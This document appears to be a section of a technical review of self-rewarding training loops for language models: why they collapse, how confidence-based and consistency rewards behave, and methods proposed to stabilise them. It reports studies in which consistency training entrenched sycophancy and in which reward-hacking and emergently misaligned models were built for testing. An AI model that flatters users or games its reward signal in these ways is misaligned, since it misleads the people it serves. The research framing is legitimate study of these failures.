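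Early gains in test scores don't show that the rewards were correct. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on 32 problems for which its original majority answer was almost always wrong. Nearly every label was wrong during training, and after 100 steps all of them were, yet accuracy on two outside competitions still rose. The researchers suggest that the model becomes more decisive in general, which helps wherever the answer it already preferred is right. Learning to format answers properly could also contribute.

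The pattern isn't specific to voting. He and colleagues compared it with four rewards based on the model's confidence, and tuned each one separately. All five raised accuracy and later lowered it, but they failed in different ways:

- Majority voting and a measure of how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform declined most slowly.
- The probability of the whole answer favoured very short answers, because every extra token multiplies it by a number below 1.
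- Two rewards for low average uncertainty filled answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict.

Even with the most stable settings that He and colleagues found, majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The timing depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200, while a version of the Qwen model already trained on another model's reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. The researchers call collapse inevitable, but that last run and the runs on small datasets show only that it had not happened by the time training ended.

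Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from later training with true answers. A paper by He and colleagues proposes using the collapse step to choose which model to train. This test takes less than a fifth of the tokens of a full run. They write that it needs no true answers, yet they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct. A developer without an answer key would need another sign, such as the jump in the reward the model gives itself.

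### Rewards tied to the model's confidence

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026) separates three properties of a self-reward that judge fidelity combines or leaves out. Noise is the average difference between the reward and the true grade. Coupling is how closely the reward follows the model's own votes. Skew is whether the errors mostly reward wrong answers or mostly fail to reward right ones, compared with random errors.

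Suppose the correct answer is \$75, but a model gives \$80 five times and \$75 three times. Majority voting gives all eight answers the wrong reward, so the noise is 1, its highest value. A softer rule rewards each answer by its share of the vote, 0.625 for \$80 and 0.375 for \$75, which lowers the noise to 0.625. If the vote goes five to three for \$75 instead, majority voting makes no errors and the softer rule has a noise of 0.375. If all eight answers are \$80, both rules have a noise of 1. Under the softer rule, greater agreement reduces the noise when the majority is right but increases it when the majority is wrong.

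Tan and colleagues studied the properties separately by training a model with 1.5 billion weights on arithmetic problems with known answers and distorting the true rewards in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning, lowered the final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same level of noise, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones, because a false reward pushes the model towards the mistake, while a missing one weakens a useful update. Coupling strengthened good updates when the majority was right and bad ones when it was wrong. In ordinary self-rewarding runs, noise grew during training and the errors shifted towards rewarding wrong answers.

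Their remedy, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), trains two copies of the model on different questions and pools their votes. Suppose the second copy gives \$75 six times and \$80 twice. The average share is then 56% for \$75 and 44% for \$80, and the majority changes to the right answer. The reward mixes the two rules:

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{share}} + \alpha\,r_{\text{majority}}$$

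The weight $\alpha$ is the pooled confidence in the majority answer. If we leave out a correction for token probabilities, $\alpha$ is 0.56 here, so the answer \$75 scores 0.81 and \$80 scores 0.19. The method also trains on fewer copies of the majority answer when confidence is low. At the end, the developer merges the two sets of model weights into one.

Tan and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, again trained on DAPO. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

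| Source of the reward | Accuracy of one attempt | At least one of eight attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's written judgement | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share of the vote | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Co-rewarding, the best earlier method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

With a single attempt, RLER recovers most of the benefit of training with true answers. But every self-rewarding method, including RLER, left the model less likely than before training to find the right answer in eight attempts (last column), while training with true answers made it slightly more likely. Sharpening makes the model repeat its most likely answer more often, so extra attempts help less.

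Explicit judgement did worst and cut accuracy to about half its starting level, so asking the model for a verdict isn't necessarily better than counting its votes. The result may reflect this model more than judging in general. He et al. found that self-checking worked much better than a confidence reward on a puzzle where the task is to find a sum that reaches a given number, and answers are easy to verify. Models trained to follow instructions also judged more reliably there than base models.

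The ensemble can't correct mistakes that both copies share, and copies of one model are likely to share many. On questions where the pooled majority was wrong, the selection step reduced the noise from 65.5% to 50.5%, so the rewards were still far from the true grades.

### Consistency training and sycophancy

Outside mathematics, where there may be no answer key to expose a confident mistake, a model can become more consistent in a fault that nobody is measuring. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion weights to produce 108 models, each with one of four faults. They then applied seven methods that make a model agree with itself. Some choose the model's most confident answer or ask it to revise or score its own work, and others train it to respond the same way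 to differently worded prompts.

The faults were sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored), emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour after training on narrow bad examples), and reliance on spurious correlations in restaurant reviews. The size of the results varied so much that Africa and Mani mainly counted the cases in which each fault became less frequent.

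| Fault | Runs | Runs in which the fault decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% |
| Spurious correlations | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% |

(The paper gives a total of 602 runs, although these groups add up to 682.)

To produce sycophancy, the researchers trained models on conversations in which a user correctly stated the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. They then tested the models on conversations in which the user stated it incorrectly. Self-refinement increased the rate of false agreement by 7.8 percentage points on average, and self-scoring by 6.0. A method that makes the model's internal activations match across prompts increased it by 18.8 points, although it reduced reward hacking by 55.2 points.

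Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable faults and weakens variable ones. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of confirmation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. This fits the sharpening derivation, in which the most common behaviour comes to dominate. But their measurement is indirect because it compares the outputs of two models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion, rather than repeated outputs of one model.

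In a control for retraining alone, models trained on one of their own answers per prompt, with no scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy by 0.7. Retraining on the model's own text may therefore explain much of the improvement in the less stable faults, while the increase in sycophancy seems to depend on choosing or revising answers. Sycophancy also increased when an outside reward model selected the answers, so the increase doesn't depend on the model judging itself. The reward model probably also gave agreeable answers higher scores.

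The warning applies most to models early in their development. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama base models, but the average change was −0.2 points in versions already trained to follow instructions. The faults were also artificial. Each experiment had only one round of consistency training, so the results show how one round changes a fault but not how the fault would develop over repeated rounds.

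### Self-judged moral arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) studied a real self-training loop on moral dilemmas, which have no answer key. At Google DeepMind, they trained a small Gemma-4 model to argue about the dilemmas and used the same model, as its weights changed, to judge the arguments. They hoped that rewarding the model for good arguments would also improve its judgements.

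A larger Gemma model extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. For each one, a logic program checked that either of two duties could be fulfilled but not both, which ruled out easy compromises. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and wrote eight answers each time. It then compared all 28 pairs in both orders, and a comparison counted as a tie if the model's preference changed with the order. The researchers also corrected the reward for length and trained for two passes.

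| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous cases that change with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect replies to people asking for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Siding with the narrator in both versions of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Correct choice of a fable's moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent and more direct, but its judgement didn't improve. Accuracy on the fables, the only test with a fixed correct answer, fell by 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8). The trained model itself scored indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing, but a larger frozen judge confirmed both changes and measured a 4.3-point rise in accepted framing. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts takes the easiest available premise, the one in the user's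 question.

The reward mostly changed the model's style. Words such as "must" and "should" became far more common under every ethical viewpoint, and the judge favoured them more than any other feature measured. Two variant runs, one on invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, showed the same split between consistency and judgement.

The same update that made the model's moral verdicts more consistent also made its grading less consistent. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the model as a judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, before and after training. The share of pairs on which its preference depended on the order of the arguments rose from 29.9% to 38.5%. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this change, because on pairs where the judge had a stable preference both before and after training, it agreed with human ratings 82.4% of the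 time before and 82.2% after.

No run used a fixed judge, so the experiment can't show whether the shared weights caused these changes or whether any judge that rewards persuasive arguments would have caused them. Prompting had a similar effect without any training. With four chosen examples of direct answers in its prompt, the original model changed only 2.1% of its verdicts when the order of the options changed, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

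## Methods for keeping the loop stable

Developers have tried to stabilise self-training loops by limiting how much the model changes, updating the judge more slowly or keeping it separate from the model being trained, training more cautiously on the judge's grades, and testing updates before keeping them. Most of these methods resemble remedies from adaptive control, but none has the guarantees that those remedies provide there. Most also slow the growth of errors without giving the model any information that could correct them.

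### Limits on how far the model moves

The KL penalty behind DPO already limits movement, but it restrains the whole run only if its reference model stays fixed.

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested an additional penalty on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with about 7 billion weights. Over two rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, Llama 2's average accuracy on five sets of science, everyday-reasoning and mathematics questions fell from 49.4% to 40.1%. With the penalty, it fell only to 48.1%. Llama 3's accuracy rose from 80.2% to 80.7% without the penalty and to 81.8% with it.

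They label this variant "KL", but the added term is

$$\lambda\,\big[e^{h_\theta(y_w)} - e^{h_\theta(y_l)}\big]^2$$

Here $e^{h_\theta(y)}$ is an answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The term is zero whenever the preferred and rejected answers become more likely by the same factor, so it limits how sharply the model separates the two answers but not how far the model moves overall.

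In control theory, the closest method to penalties on a model's answer probabilities is leakage, which pulls a learned parameter back towards a fixed value. The resemblance is loose because the penalties don't act directly on the model's weights, and very different weights can give the same probabilities on the training questions.

A reset restores the model's original weights at fixed intervals. In the test-time training experiments of Luo and colleagues, resets frequent enough to remove most of the closed loop's harm kept only 44% of the benefit of learning from human text, because a reset erases useful changes along with harmful ones. Smaller updates seem to work less well than resets. Updates at a sixteenth of their normal size kept about as much of the benefit but left a third of the harm, and updates at half size left 87% of the harm. The comparison is rough because the runs used different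 books.

### Slower and separate judges

The drawback of a frozen judge is that it can't improve. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, look for a compromise in mathematics training without an answer key. They use two copies of the model, a student that learns and a teacher that supplies the labels. Each training step works as follows:

1. The teacher answers each question eight times, and its most common answer becomes the label.
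2. The student answers eight times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the label.
3. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.

With $T_k$ for the teacher's weights and $S_k$ for the student's, the third step is a moving average:

$$T_k = \alpha_k\,T_{k-1} + (1-\alpha_k)\,S_k$$

During training, $\alpha_k$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, so the teacher moves 1% of the way toward the student per step at first and 0.01% at the end. After 300 steps on this schedule, the original model would still make up about 22% of the teacher.

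The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base on four mathematics tests after training on two sets of questions.

| Source of the labels | Trained on MATH | Trained on DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 58.6% | 57.9% |
| Frozen original model | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Slowly updated teacher | 60.3% | 61.3% |
| True answers | 60.3% | 65.0% |

Training with the slow teacher's labels worked as well as training on true answers for the easier MATH questions, but not for DAPO. The slow teacher did better than the frozen one because its labels became more accurate as the student improved, while the frozen teacher's accuracy barely changed. When the current model supplied the labels, they improved briefly and then became almost all wrong. Test scores for this method are still high, presumably because they come from versions saved before the collapse, so the table probably understates the value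 of a stable run. The model averaged only 31% before training and scored 28% on the easy GSM8K problems, so some of the gain in every row may come from learning the answer format.

In another version, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewords each question, and the majority answer to one wording serves as the label for the other. This version was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO, perhaps because the current model still supplied the labels. Combining it with the slow teacher did not further improve Qwen3-8B-Base's average performance.

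The nearest idea in control theory is separation of time scales, in which the controller's settings change much more slowly than the plant responds. But unlike a plant, which doesn't learn from the controller's mistakes, this teacher gradually absorbs any lasting error the student makes. The training curves cover roughly 300 steps, and He and colleagues' most stable version of majority voting took about 1,000 steps to collapse, so these runs can't show whether the slow teacher prevents collapse or delays it.

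### Weighting grades by agreement between rounds

CREAM treats disagreement between judges from successive rounds as a sign that their grades are unreliable. The current model writes five answers to each question and scores each one by how much its log-probability has risen relative to the original model, the quantity $h_\theta(y)$ in DPO. CREAM uses this score because written verdicts worked badly with models of this size. The previous round's model then scores the same answers.

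The agreement rate $C$ is the share of answer pairs that the two models rank in the same order. Five answers form ten pairs, so if the models agree on eight of them, $C$ is 0.8. (This is a rescaled version of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings.) Training then mixes the ordinary loss with the loss for the reversed preference:

$$C\,L(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,L(y_l, y_w)$$

For a single pair, this loss is smallest when

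$$\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)] = \log\frac{C}{1-C}$$

The right-hand side is about 1.39 when $C = 0.8$ and zero when $C = 0.5$, in which case the model learns no preference from the pair. Ordinary DPO has no such stopping point, because its loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

The algorithm averages $C$ over all the questions in a round, so it applies the same degree of caution to every pair, reliable or doubtful. Wang and colleagues, however, present the method as a way to concentrate on reliable pairs.

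After two rounds, Llama 3 scored 83.4% with CREAM and 80.7% with ordinary self-rewarding, while Llama 2 scored 50.5% and 40.1%. When Wang and colleagues instead trained the models on grades from a separate reward model with access to the benchmarks' labels, Llama 3 scored 82.1% and Llama 2 scored 59.4%. CREAM prevented Llama 2's decline but gave it little of the improvement that came from outside grades.

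With CREAM, the share of pairs on which successive judges agreed rose from 73% to 92%, compared with a rise from 39% to 46% in the ordinary loop. Two unrelated rankings would agree on about 50%. But the accuracy of CREAM's rankings never exceeded 70%, and successive models can agree because they share a mistake. If both prefer \$80, $C$ is high and training reinforces the error.

CREAM is closest to a dead zone, but it estimates reliability from two models that probably share many errors, whereas a dead zone relies on an outside bound on the disturbance. Zhu and colleagues found that CREAM reduced but didn't prevent the damage to Llama-3.2-3B, the model that declined on ordinary safety questions. After three rounds with CREAM, 56.4% of its answers were safe, 11 points more than without it but far below the starting level.

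### Restoring the contrast between answers

DPO trains a model on the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer, and that difference can shrink as the loop continues. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in Llama-3.1-8B over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The gap between the two answers' scores, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the answers became more alike.

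Let $m$ stand for $\beta[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]$. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ is never larger than 1, so the gradient is zero if the difference in square brackets is zero. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so if both answers begin with the same 40 tokens, those tokens contribute equally to both terms and cancel. Only the tokens from the first difference onwards can contribute to the gradient, so a pair of identical answers leaves the weights unchanged.

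Wang and colleagues prove that the difference in brackets is at most a constant times the distance between the two representations. The constant depends on the pair, so the bound guarantees a vanishing gradient only if the constant doesn't grow as the distance shrinks. A small gap in scores doesn't guarantee a vanishing gradient either, because two very different answers of equal quality can still produce a large one, though the preference between them is then mostly noise. The paper describes a vanishing gradient as collapse, but it makes the model stop learning, which is less serious than getting worse.

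Their remedy takes rejected answers from the past and preferred ones from a temporary future model:

1. The current model and the original model each write seven answers to a question, and the current model scores all of them.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the preferred one. The lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces the temporary future model.
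4. The future model writes seven more answers, and the current model scores them. If the best of these beats the preferred answer, it takes its place.
5. DPO on the improved pairs turns the current model into the next one, and the future model is no longer needed.

With this method, Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. Each method used four DPO training runs, which amounted to two rounds of the new method and four of the ordinary one. Total compute may still differ, because the new method generates up to 21 answers per question in each round. Wang and colleagues also report that the new method scored 2.7 points higher than the best ordinary version on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy.

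This method resembles persistent excitation in that it keeps the training data informative. But the information comes from other versions of the same model instead of a plant, and the current self-judge still determines which answer is better. Restoring the training signal can therefore prolong a bad run as well as a good one. If the judge scores \$80 above \$75, a model that has almost stopped writing \$75 would, without this method, soon have nothing left to learn from. With it, the original model would supply new \$75 answers for the judge to reject, and training would keep pushing the model towards \$80.

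### Protecting the judge from answer training

Zhu and colleagues designed Projection Decoupling to limit how much training on answers changes a judge that shares the same weights. Before training, they choose 16 questions and have the original model answer them. For each answered question, they calculate a verdict score, the log-probability of the verdict "safe" minus that of "unsafe". At the start of every round, they use the gradients of the 16 scores to find which weight changes would most affect the judge.

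Let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular directions of length one that together span those gradients. If the training algorithm proposes a weight change $\Delta$, the method applies

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta - \alpha\,QQ^{T}\Delta$$

Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ halves the part of the update that would change the verdicts on the probes, as long as the change is small. For example, if a model has only two weights and its verdicts depend only on the first, an update of $(3, 4)$ becomes $(1.5, 4)$.

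At the end of training, Llama-3.2-3B answered 84.4% of ordinary questions safely, well above its result with CREAM but below its starting level. Three models that were more stable scored only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower with the method than with unprotected training. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method added 2.4% to the running time and raised peak CPU memory from 2 to 15 gigabytes.

Zhu and colleagues also trained on difficult questions, chosen because the self-judge often disagreed with GPT-5 about the answers. This stress test directly compares several methods after three rounds. The "smaller steps" row shows a run whose updates were the same size as those in the Projection Decoupling run, but whose direction was left unchanged.

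| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, safe answers | Qwen-2.5-7B, safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.9% | 86.6% |
| Smaller steps | 79.4% | 67.3% |
| CREAM | 80.2% | 71.2% |
| Projection Decoupling | 85.2% | 81.7% |
| Frozen judge | 87.7% | 79.4% |

Without any of these changes, Llama-3.1-8B ended at 74.5%. Smaller steps therefore account for about half of Projection Decoupling's gain on that model, and the choice of directions accounts for the rest. No method kept either model at its starting level. Neither Projection Decoupling nor the frozen judge was better on both models, and the differences come from single runs.

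Projection Decoupling removes helpful changes to the judge as well as harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues used outside labels to classify what it removed from Llama-3.1-8B's updates in the third round. On ordinary questions, 45% of the removed part, measured by squared size, would have improved the judge and 40% would have harmed it. On the difficult questions, the shares were 15% and 76%. The method therefore helps most when training is already damaging the judge, but a developer without an oracle may not know when that is happening. The probes also need to match the task. Safety probes raised accuracy on a general knowledge test by only 2.8 points under the same kind of stress.

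Projection Decoupling only loosely resembles projection in control theory. It only halves certain changes and sets no boundary for the weights, so the judge can still drift a long way over many rounds.

### Testing an update before keeping it

Settlement, the acceptance test of Luo and colleagues, checks whether an update helps the model predict text that it didn't write. The model first calculates a weight change $\delta$ from its own text but doesn't apply it yet. When an independent human-written passage $q$ arrives, the method compares the loss $L$ on that passage with and without the change:

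$$A = L(q; W) - L(q; W+\delta)$$

It keeps the update if $A$ is zero or positive. If no new passage arrives, it uses saved human text instead.

The endpoint gap is the final loss on human text minus that of a run that discards every update from generated text. Settlement left a gap of 0.07 nats at 125M and −0.02 at 760M, and neither differs clearly from zero. Without the test, the gaps were 3.18 and 1.26 nats. But Settlement prevented damage mainly by rejecting nearly all updates from generated text, accepting only 22 of 936 at 125M and 18 of 312 at 760M.

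When all the text was human-written, the test accepted 89 of 113 updates and gave a slightly larger improvement than accepting them all, 0.053 nats compared with 0.045. Each update has to pass with the previously accepted updates already applied. When Luo and colleagues instead tested 113 updates from human text separately and then added them together, every one passed, but the combined change raised the loss by 1.09 nats.

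A developer who knows which text the model wrote can skip the updates from that text. This worked slightly better than Settlement when the source labels were correct and clearly worse when 39% or more were wrong. Source labels can't help an agent that learns only from its own actions, because all its training examples have the same source. On the simulated shopping site, Luo and colleagues used the task's reward as the test instead of human text. Settlement kept 10 of 180 blocks of updates, and 18.5% of purchases were fully correct, slightly more than without learning. Keeping every update lowered that share below the level without learning. On the household tasks, the agent completed 88% to 94% with Settlement, also more than without learning.

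Among control methods, Settlement is closest to the certified change, but it offers a test rather than a proof. An update that improves prediction of one passage would pass the test even if it damaged the model's arithmetic. The method also needs two extra evaluations for each update and a supply of trustworthy outside data.

### Which methods add outside information

The table shows the main cost of each method and whether it brings new outside information into the loop.

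| Method | Nearest control idea | Main cost | New outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on movement | Leakage | Restrains useful changes too | No |
| Resets | Leakage | Lose more than half of useful learning in one test | No |
| Frozen judge | Stopping adaptation | The judge can't improve | No |
| Slowly updated teacher | Separation of time scales | A second set of answers to every question | No |
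| CREAM | Dead zone | A second ranking of every answer | No |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding | Persistent excitation | A temporary model in every round | No |
| Projection Decoupling | Projection | Blocks some improvements to the judge | No |
| Settlement | Certified change | Human text or task rewards for every test | Yes |

Only Settlement uses new outside information to decide what the model keeps. In the version of Co-rewarding that rewords questions, an outside model provides new wordings but not answers. The other methods slow the loop or keep the model learning, without checking whether the model is improving.

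Some of these methods, such as a reset, a frozen judge or a penalty based on the original model, also preserve what the model learned before the loop began. They keep older human data influential because that data shaped the original weights. This helps when the original judge is mostly right and training would make it worse. These methods can't correct a mistake the judge had from the start, such as a preference for \$80, and Projection Decoupling helps preserve such a mistake. Even Settlement would reveal the mistake only if its outside test involved this kind of arithmetic.

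A developer can't rank all eight methods from the published results. Zhu and colleagues compared CREAM, a frozen judge and Projection Decoupling on the same safety questions, and Tan and colleagues found that RLER scored about two points higher than Co-rewarding in mathematics. But the main tests of Temporal Self-Rewarding measured how often its answers were preferred to those from ordinary self-rewarding and other training methods, and didn't include CREAM or a slow teacher. Settlement succeeded in its main experiments, but these had no self-judge, so they don't show how well it would work in a loop that trains on its own grades.
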